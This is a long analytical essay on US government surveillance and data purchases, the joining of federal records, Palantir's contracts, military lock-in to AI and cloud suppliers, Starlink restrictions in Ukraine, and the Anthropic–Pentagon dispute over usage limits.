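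The Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how the government gets data from companies. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records they share with a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. This *third-party doctrine* became much more important once people's phones began sending their location to companies all day. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for phone companies' records of a customer's past movements, which police now generally need a warrant to obtain. The Court called the decision narrow and said it did not cover real-time tracking, security cameras or national security, among other things.

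In June 2026 the Supreme Court went much further in *Chatrie v. United States*, ruling that police conducted a search when they obtained phone location records from Google, even though the records covered a short period and users had shared their location with the company. The vote was 6–3, according to *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* (Macdonald, 2026). Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia had used a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 metres of the crime. Google's records gave each phone's position about every two minutes, often to within 20 metres. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, so the ruling doesn't ban geofence warrants.

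*Commercially available data* is personal data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy from a broker without a warrant. Much of it comes from phone apps and web browsing. In *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans’ Data*, published by his office, the Republican congressman Warren Davidson calls such purchases a loophole, because agencies can buy the kind of location data for which the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* decision requires a warrant. Brookings lists the tax agency, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Defense among the buyers of location data.

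The reasoning in *Chatrie* depends on how much the data reveals and whether the user reasonably regards it as private, and neither changes when a company agrees to sell the data to the government. The best argument for these purchases is that the broker sells willingly, and it seems odd to forbid a detective to buy records of a person's movements that an advertiser can buy. However, police can arrest people and advertisers can't. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026), the law professor Daniel Solove answers "Maybe" to the question of whether the government can still buy such data.

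### Proposals to restrict purchases

Congress has debated for several years whether to ban law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would impose such a ban, passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee added similar language to a major funding bill, according to Demand Progress' *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026).

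According to the Office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026), the amendment would bar the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the firearms agency ATF from spending public money on the personal data of people living or travelling in the United States. Of the four buyers that Brookings lists, the amendment covers only the FBI. Limits in funding bills normally expire with the funding, so Congress would have to renew the amendment to keep it in force.

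A broader bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 7901, would extend Section 702 for four years and permanently ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. Americans for Responsible Innovation backs the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would require a warrant to search for Americans' messages, except in emergencies. Opponents say this requirement would slow urgent investigations. In 2023 the government's privacy watchdog reported that agencies had not shown searches for Americans' messages to be nearly as valuable as the Section 702 programme as a whole.

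Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year court approval from March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Intelligence leaders asked Congress in November to restore the law. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) reported a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably demand reforms, takes over. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, support renewal in the outgoing Congress, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether the defence bill would include Section 702. If it does so without the reforms, supporters of a purchase ban will lose their best leverage.

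The public also knows little about what agencies buy. In September 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on intelligence agencies' data purchases, with some figures on spending and the amount of sensitive data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, says the report widened the transparency gap between those agencies and federal law enforcement, which discloses less. Without similar figures from law enforcement agencies, it is hard to tell whether a ban on such purchases would end a few contracts or a large part of their work.

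### Joining federal records

Agencies can also use data the government already holds, without having to buy it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to remove "information silos", or barriers to sharing records, as far as the law allows. The order's stated aims were to cut duplication and to detect fraud and overpayments. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Elon Musk led at the time, sought access to payment, tax, personnel and Social Security systems. According to Brookings, a White House spokesperson confirmed that DOGE was combining data from different agencies but did not say which data or how DOGE would protect them. A whistleblower alleged that DOGE staff carried backpacks full of laptops, each with access to a different agency's systems.

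Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to compare records, for example to find pensions still being paid to people listed as dead in another database. But early checks found little fraud. When DOGE added fraud checks to some Social Security claims made by telephone, only 2 of 110,000 claims had a high probability of being fraudulent, while the processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. In 2003, after a public outcry, Congress ended funding for a larger project, Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search public and private databases for signs of terrorism.

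The best-documented case of joined records is SAVE, a DHS system that Congress created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. It used to search mainly immigration records, one person at a time, and generally couldn't confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States. An order in March 2025 required DHS to help states check the citizenship of voters. Two months later, DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records and let users search for many people at once.

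A state can now upload a list of voters' names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers to DHS. DHS sends the list to the Social Security Administration, which checks it against its records and returns information on citizenship, place of birth and whether each person has died. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, DHS receives the full number for its records. The state then sees which voters are confirmed citizens and may have to ask the rest for proof of citizenship.

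In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in June 2026 that the new system violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the agencies had launched it without the required notice and had used citizenship data they knew was unreliable, and she set aside the whole overhaul. States had cancelled the voter registrations of some citizens whom SAVE wrongly identified as non-citizens.

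The government appealed and asked to keep using the system in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its central arguments too late. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court put the June ruling on hold in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

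The justices disagreed about a 1996 law that bars officials and agencies from restricting the exchange of citizenship and immigration information with DHS, regardless of any other law. The majority thought this law probably overrides the privacy laws, since officials would otherwise have to break one law to obey another. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied that the 1996 law restrains officials and agencies, whereas here another law forbids the disclosure. The majority called that distinction illusory. The Court's order is based on the likely outcome of the appeal and is not a final decision, but states can use the system while the case continues.

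The majority's reasoning covers information about citizenship and immigration, so it doesn't open tax or medical records in general. But it shows how a clause in one law can remove protections that people thought they had under another. SAVE matches names and numbers by ordinary methods that require neither advanced AI nor a dominant AI company. SAVE is strong evidence that a government can gain new ways to act on citizens by joining its own records, but it provides little evidence about the power of companies.

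### Palantir's work for civilian agencies

Palantir sells software that combines separate databases so that an organisation's staff can search them and act on the results. In February 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed a five-year purchasing agreement with the company worth up to $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B to deploy AI and data analytics* (2026). The agreement sets prices and terms in advance, so agencies can buy Palantir's products without a separate competition each time, and they pay only for what they order. It covers Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the department's border, disaster and cybersecurity agencies. DHS expects to use the software to manage investigations, identify threats and plan operations. The software can draw on enforcement, biometric, financial and travel records.

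ICE awarded Palantir about $30 million in April 2025 for a system called ImmigrationOS, meant to help choose people to deport and to track those who leave. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool for ICE, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be current. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department, according to the report. Since the 2010s, Palantir has also supplied IRS criminal investigators with software for linking financial records.

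Palantir has denied the allegation that it is building a single database on all Americans. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the administration had expanded the company's work across agencies, which could make it easier to merge their data. In April 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued DHS, ICE, the tax agency, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for records of how they use personal data in Palantir's systems. The suit, which the group lists as open, is a request for documents based on the group's suspicions, and is not evidence of what the agencies have done. The available evidence shows that several agencies use Palantir's software, but doesn't establish that the software combines all their records.

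Palantir describes itself as a data processor. It says it doesn't collect or sell personal data, that each customer decides what goes into its system and who can see it, and that its software can restrict access and record every search. Those controls can help prevent or expose misuse by an official who looks up a former partner. They protect people less when the agency has approved the search, unless a court or an independent inspector can examine the records.

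### Whether the contractor gains power

Palantir's account suggests an objection to premise 3. On this view, a contractor like Palantir earns money from processing government data but is no more powerful than a company that sells cars to the police, because the power to use the data belongs to the state.

The objection is largely right about direct surveillance. The Privacy Act applies to systems that contractors run for an agency, and the contractors' employees face the same criminal penalties as the agency's. If Palantir's employees secretly looked up a senator in a government system, they would risk prosecution, and the company could lose the government customers who provide about 55% of its revenue. Agency officials might be able to run the same search lawfully if they could connect it to their duties.

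Unlike a police car, software that ranks people by risk suggests whom to arrest and influences which cases an official sees first. An official with 200 names and time to review only 20 will probably start at the top of the list. The agency can change the ranking only if it has people who understand how the system works, and some of those people may work for the contractor. The company's power is limited because it can't order an arrest, and its choices affect people only while the agency accepts them.

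A contractor may also become hard to replace. The DHS agreement could make this more likely, because buying more from Palantir will be easier than holding a new competition. So far, though, the contracts show only what Späth and Molinero Junior call privatisation, and there is no clear public evidence of state capture in Palantir's civilian work. (Its military contracts raise the question of dependence more sharply.)

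Using the same supplier across government also makes it easier to join agencies' records later. Connecting the tax agency's data with ICE's takes permission and a good deal of engineering if they use different systems, but may take little more than permission if they share a platform. The easier connection would mainly benefit the president or whoever else could grant that permission. At least for surveillance, Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend for governments than for their contractors.

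Suppliers can sometimes limit a government's power by refusing to help, as Anthropic did when it sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. A refusal protects people only if the government can't easily get the same capability elsewhere.

### What people tell chatbots

AI developers collect one kind of surveillance data directly from their users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and legal problems, and they paste in documents from work. A search for "divorce lawyer" suggests that someone may be planning a divorce, but a long conversation may also reveal why, when, and what they are hiding from their spouse. A developer whose users include civil servants and journalists could learn about policies and investigations before the public does.

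A developer can also read these conversations cheaply, because it owns the models and already has much of the data on machines it controls. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which its Claude model summarises and groups users' conversations so that staff can study general patterns without reading individual chats. A developer that removed the privacy protections could use the same approach to sort users by political opinion. There is no good evidence that any developer has done so, and one that was caught would probably lose many customers. In most countries, Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them, a practice it began in December 2025.

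Contracts give large customers more protection than free users get. Developers generally promise not to train on business customers' conversations without permission, and some customers can arrange for the developer to keep no copies. Free users have to rely on the developer's standard terms, which can change. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict what a company does with its own records, because it limits only the government.

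Several kinds of outsiders can force a developer to disclose users' conversations. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in May 2025 to keep even chats that users had deleted. That duty mostly ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had done nothing to become involved in the case.

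Police can use warrants to get data about chatbot users from AI companies. Forbes reported in October 2025 that federal investigators had obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user from prompts that the investigators already had. After *Chatrie*, police probably need a warrant for the contents of a conversation, because the Supreme Court compared location histories to emails and documents that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. But a warrant is often easy to get when there is evidence of a crime, and telling a chatbot something doesn't make it legally privileged. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude about his own case.

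Users outside the United States have weaker protection against American intelligence agencies. Section 702 lets the agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants and obliges American communications and cloud providers to hand over the data. Congress widened the definition of those providers in 2024, and the new definition could plausibly cover companies that run chatbots. H.R. 7901 would repeal it. The Privacy Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it wouldn't help most foreign users once an agency had their conversations.

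Vincent and colleagues propose that organisations representing large groups of people bargain with AI companies over how the companies use data, including conversation records. Such an organisation could win limits on training or advertising, and it would have more leverage than one user who threatens to leave, but it couldn't exempt its members from a warrant. Storing less data would protect them better against warrants, because a developer that really deletes conversations after 30 days has nothing older to hand over. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to send the developer any conversations, although the police could still seize the computer.

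## Governments and armies that depend on a few suppliers

A company can gain power over a government by supplying something the government can't do without. How much an agency relies on a product depends on how long the product would take to replace, what would fail in the meantime, and who can change or withdraw it.

As the example of Cedar, the invented air-defence supplier, showed, a buyer can learn little about any of them from the price. Two products that look alike can differ in who controls them. A developer can alter or switch off a model that an army rents over a network, but it can't do either to an open-weight model running on the army's own servers.

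### How lock-in builds up

Agencies usually become locked in to a supplier through choices that made sense at the time, such as how a system organises its data. Software that combines military databases needs a map that links records to the things they describe, so that a maintenance log and a radar track can be matched to the same aircraft. A former Pentagon programme leader, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls this ontology management and lists it first among the technologies in which the Pentagon is investing heavily. An agency can usually export its raw records, but if the map exists only in one supplier's format, a new supplier has to rebuild it.

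Systems that handle classified information also need formal approval to operate, and the engineers who run them need security clearances. A rival with a better product may lack both the approval and the cleared engineers.

AI companies attract government agencies with low introductory prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of chatbot access for $1, and Google followed at 47 cents. An agency saves money and loses little if it leaves when the price rises, but leaving can be hard. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given agencies free security upgrades after a wave of hacking, and that many later paid for them because switching would have been costly and cumbersome.

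Enterprise agreements, which cover everything an agency buys from one company, can make it cheaper to buy more from that company than to try another. Suppose an agency has spent $90 million with a supplier that takes 10% off the whole bill once it reaches $100 million. Another $10 million purchase brings the bill to $100 million, and the discount brings it back to $90 million. The extra purchase is therefore free, a price no rival can beat, however efficient it is. A rival could much more easily match a discount on only the extra purchases.

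An agency that buys its technology for long enough may lose the staff who could evaluate it or specify a replacement. Americans for Responsible Innovation illustrates the difficulty of hiring such staff with a fictional data scientist who wants to work for the Pentagon but has an offer of $145,000 plus equity from a mid-tier technology firm.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence and combat. The public knew little about the terms until a lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes these records.

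The records show that the companies both sell to the military and advise it. They can receive briefings on missions and threats, data for testing models on military tasks, and the department's plans for adopting AI. In return, they comment on those plans and help "inform" the department's AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff join military officials in simulated crises, and the companies forecast the risks their own future models might create. Google also briefs officials on how adversaries use AI. An amendment dated 27 February 2026 lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military, including in the combatant commands that run operations.

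Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. But few outsiders know what the next generation of models will be able to do, so a buyer would be foolish not to ask the companies. Their advice is ordinary influence as long as officials can check it and reject it. Kane and Chaudhry argue, however, in their War on the Rocks article *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), that the department can't independently verify what any of its AI vendors deliver.

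In two of the documents, the department asks OpenAI to minimise how often its models refuse military requests. Both parties told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The section on oversight of the system is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce those limits.

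Military staff can use several companies' models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceX's Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how Claude can be used.

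The Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026 with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and the open-weight developer Reflection, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* also lists Oracle. Only three of the eight, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, are frontier developers, so the Pentagon has fewer suppliers to choose from for top models.

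An official told Vincent that the department is building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock". It has largely succeeded for everyday office work, because an officer who drafts a memo with Gemini can open ChatGPT instead. Software built around one model is harder to switch to another, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions and someone has to retest the software.

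### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

The U.S. Army has concentrated much of its software buying in one company. In July 2025 it merged 75 contracts involving Palantir into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years (U.S. Army, 2025). Other parts of the Defense Department can also use the agreement. The Army expects volume discounts, faster purchases and savings on reseller fees.

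The agreement includes licences for the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets. The system combines satellite images, drone footage, radar, phone locations and social media, and its AI tools recommend what to strike and with which weapons. The military has used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), Toh and Mullins point out that public money paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the United States and its allies. The department therefore can't simply hand the software to another company to maintain.

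Maven's main supplier has become harder to replace as the military has come to rely on the system. Google was the main industry partner when the project began in 2017, but it withdrew the next year after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir quickly took over. Maven was then a trial project for analysing drone footage. Commands across the military now use it to plan operations.

Maven now includes language models. US Central Command used Claude through Maven in its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. If Maven can run several developers' models, the military depends less on each developer but more on Palantir, whose platform connects the models to the data.

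### Contract ceilings and actual spending

Headlines about military AI usually give a contract's ceiling, the most an agency may spend. *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub, also gives figures for money awarded or received.

| Arrangement | Ceiling | Actual money |
|---|---|---|
| AI prototypes from four developers | $800 million in total | The Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start |
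| Army agreement with Palantir | $10 billion over up to ten years | No guaranteed amount; Palantir took in $903 million from all defence work in fiscal year 2025 |
| Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | $9 billion | About $1 billion awarded by March 2026 |

The Army's agreement would average at most $1 billion a year, only slightly more than Palantir already received from defence. Lockheed Martin, the largest US military contractor, took in $76 billion in the same year. The department plans to spend only about $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029, but Maven helps direct many of the weapons bought with the rest of its budget of about $1 trillion a year.

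### The Navy system that couldn't leave Azure

The best-documented case of lock-in is a cloud system run for the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the US Navy's ships. In 2025, the command gave Microsoft a new contract without a competition and had to explain why in *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*.

Fifteen US Navy organisations use a system built on Microsoft's Azure cloud for weapons testing, wargames and tracking which ships are ready for action. Its builders relied on Azure's tools for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and moving data between classification levels. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) says another provider would have to rebuild the system "from the ground up" and get new security approvals. That would take at least 36 months, during which the Navy would have to pay to keep the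 old version running. Amazon, Google and Oracle all told NAVSEA that they couldn't support the system as it stood or in the time available.

The published justification does not disclose the costs, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on contract disputes, gives them in *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026). Leaving Microsoft would have cost the Navy an estimated $80 million, while the new order was worth about $64.6 million over three years. The Navy would therefore have lost money by switching even if a competitor had offered three years of service for free.

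Even over ten years, the competitor could take over for only the last seven, which would cost about $151 million at Microsoft's price. It would have to charge at least 53% less than Microsoft for the savings to cover the $80 million cost of switching. The same command has a similar problem with Amazon. In a second decision, *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), GAO reports that leaving Amazon's cloud would also take at least 36 months and would cost $75 million, nearly as much as the $75.7 million order.

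NAVSEA produced these estimates to justify skipping a competition, so it had no reason to keep them low. AI coding tools might also shorten the rebuilding, though probably not the security approvals. Still, the three competitors' replies are good evidence that the command was stuck with its supplier, at least for the next contract.

Having several suppliers elsewhere in the Navy didn't help. ExecutiveBiz's *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* reports that the Navy has orders with all four large cloud providers. It awarded Google's and Oracle's through competition (U.S. Navy, 2025). The Navy can choose among these providers when it builds a new system, but that doesn't make an old system easier to move from one provider to another.

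There is no evidence that Microsoft used its position to get anything from the Navy except payment. Its prices also had to pass a comparison with the government's own estimate and a catalogue of agreed prices. NAVSEA is moving to Bluewater, an architecture that the government designed and owns, and plans to package future software to run on any cloud.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience with SpaceX shows what can happen when a supplier restricts an army's service. Ukrainian forces use Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, and a military version called Starshield to control drones and communicate at the front. Neither is an AI product, but SpaceX also develops AI models and owns some of the largest AI data centres.

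Ukrainian soldiers began to report restrictions on Starshield on the morning of 14 October 2026, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026). The restrictions surprised the authorities and disrupted military operations and logistics, according to *Ukraine says SpaceX restricted Starlink services, disrupting military operations* (Butenko, Yeung and colleagues, 2026). The Defence Ministry said the next day that the system was working again, but disruption at the front lasted more than a week. On 24 October, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Starlink and Starshield were both back to their earlier speeds and that this had improved Ukraine's defence against Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

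That day Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, acknowledged that the company had slowed Starlink, according to the Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026). He said Ukraine had broken the civilian service's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes. Ukrainian officials deny breaking the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

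Responsibility for the limits on Starshield is less clear. The Pentagon funds Starshield and SpaceX operates it, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine's battlefield operations* (2026). Musk says the US military and ultimately the president decide on any limits. A White House source told reporters that the administration had nothing to do with the disruption, which came during a dispute between Zelenskyy and President Trump. Republican Senator Thom Tillis said he would ask the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

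Musk's own account of Starlink is enough to show that one company's decision affected a country's defence. In an earlier case, which Musk confirmed in 2023, he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. A private company was judging which strikes were acceptable in the middle of a war, though a company can have good reasons not to take part in killing, and its terms of service may say so in advance. If Musk is also right about Starshield, the same case shows that a supplier's government has power over a foreign army that relies on its companies.

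Ukraine can't quickly replace SpaceX's Starlink. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites, while its nearest competitor, the French firm Eutelsat, has just over 600, according to *Ukraine's Starlink woes spur Europe to look for non-Musk alternatives* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026). In November, Zelenskyy said that restrictions on Starlink had returned and were making it harder to intercept Russian drones (*Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says*, Euronews, 2026).

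By December, however, Ukraine was finding workarounds for Starlink, and its NATO allies wanted their own networks (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). A supplier that uses its leverage gives every customer a reason to depend on it less, though new satellites may take years to arrive.

### An Israeli unit that lost its cloud service

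A customer that can move its data quickly is less vulnerable to a supplier cutting off service. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in the Netherlands. The next month Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

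According to the Guardian's sources, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Stored recordings are much easier to move than a system like NAVSEA's, and the article in effect gave the unit several weeks' notice. Microsoft probably couldn't end the surveillance by controlling what ran on its own machines.

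### The case for rebuilding public capacity

Toh and Mullins trace the Pentagon's dependence to decisions that long predate AI. During the Second World War, government planners set prices and allocated scarce materials. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left technology development to companies, expecting competition to make it faster and cheaper. It also cut back its own ability to build weapons and manage purchases. After the Cold War, the defence industry merged into a handful of firms, and costs did not fall.

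They want the government to regain the ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, above all the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence. The military would still buy commercial technology, but it would have to accept higher initial costs and some inefficiency while it built up expertise. Foreign Affairs' *What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (2026) similarly argues that defence will never be a normal competitive market and that Washington should invest in its own ability to oversee production and manage competition.

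If the military owned the map of the data, it could connect a different company's tools to it, which would weaken one of the strongest forms of lock-in. A modest precedent for public development is GAMECHANGER, an AI tool for searching the Pentagon's own rules and policies. According to Brookings, the Pentagon developed it with the contractor Booz Allen after an employee pushed for it, and it went into use in 2020. But a document search tool is far simpler than a targeting system, and the history that Toh and Mullins tell shows only that outsourcing disappointed, not that public development would have cost less.

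Requiring more contractors to disclose their costs would be a cheaper way to improve the government's position when it has only one possible supplier. The Truth in Negotiations Act already requires some contractors to certify their costs, so that officials can tell whether a price is reasonable. Congress has raised the threshold for this requirement from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million, roughly ten times as high even after inflation, and has exempted companies that don't usually work for the military. Toh and Ayoub think these disclosures matter most where competition is weak. Critics reply that the paperwork delays purchases and deters new companies, which would leave the government with even fewer suppliers.

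Contracts could also require suppliers to give months of notice before restricting or withdrawing a service, and let the agency keep running the current version during that time. Every year, the agency could rehearse moving to a second supplier. These measures would cost money and wouldn't stop a supplier willing to break its contract, but they would shorten the time an army went without the service.

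### The case for buying from companies

The best argument for commercial supply is that the government benefits from research that other customers pay for. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, about fifty times the ceiling of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon. Matching that spending would cost the Pentagon about $40 billion a year, or 4% of its budget, and it might still end up with a worse model. Toh and Mullins largely avoid this objection because their priority is the military's data systems, which no commercial customer will pay to build.

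Competition also lets the military switch suppliers if it plans ahead. It has several models on GenAI.mil and four companies competing for new cloud systems. Project Maven continued after Google left it in 2018.

Defence also provides only a small share of most large AI companies' revenue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine notable AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, which is about 2% of Microsoft's total revenue in the year to June 2025. If OpenAI received the full $200 million from its 2025 agreement in one year, that would be 0.4% of its annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

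These figures are strong evidence that the largest AI companies do not owe their wealth to military contracts. They are weaker evidence that armies don't depend on these companies, because a company that earns 0.4% of its revenue from a customer can afford to lose that customer. The Pentagon has more financial leverage over Palantir, which gets most of its revenue from governments. An army needs other means, such as the law, to influence a developer that has little need for its money.

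## How governments direct or punish AI companies

A government that has little financial leverage over a supplier can still use the law. Premise 4 is that nothing, including the state's own force, cancels the power companies get from controlling AI, so it is false if governments can reliably overrule those companies. The US government has at least six ways to try to overrule them.

| Lever | Legal basis | Recent use |
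|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | An agency's freedom to decide what it buys and on what terms | January 2026 order to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract |
| Exclusion from procurement | Section 3252 of Title 10; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, 2026 |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Mandatory reports on large AI models under President Biden; a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
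| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China |
| Ownership stakes | Grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a related defence programme, exchanged for shares | About 10% of Intel, August 2025 |
| Legal demands for data | Stored Communications Act of 1986; Section 702 | Warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user, 2025 |

An agency can refuse to buy from a developer by changing its contract terms or excluding it as a supplier, but a developer with plenty of other customers loses little. The Defense Production Act goes further and lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. There is no public record of an administration using the act to make a developer supply a model. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to make something it doesn't sell, such as a model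 retrained to refuse fewer requests.

Export licence requirements can cost a company far more than a lost contract. When the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The arrangement is legally doubtful because the law forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. But a company that will soon need another licence has little reason to challenge it.

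The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, using grants it had already awarded the company. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has less formal control than a shareholder with a stake that size usually would.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

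The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the hardest test of these powers so far. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the military always forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

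In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. (Agencies can, for example, lawfully buy a great deal of personal data.)

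The Pentagon's main argument was that the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company", in the words of Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering (Toh and Mullins). Unlike a president who misuses the army, Amodei can't be voted out. Thayer (2026) also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

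The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who had the right to decide on such uses.

The Pentagon's argument would be very strong against a company that could halt an operation. It is weaker against one that declines to sell for certain purposes while other suppliers are available, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many others to choose from. The government also largely interprets for itself what "lawful" means, often in secret, so voters may never learn about uses they would have objected to.

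### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

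The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced a *supply-chain risk designation*, a finding that bars a supplier from certain federal work on security grounds. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to the military.

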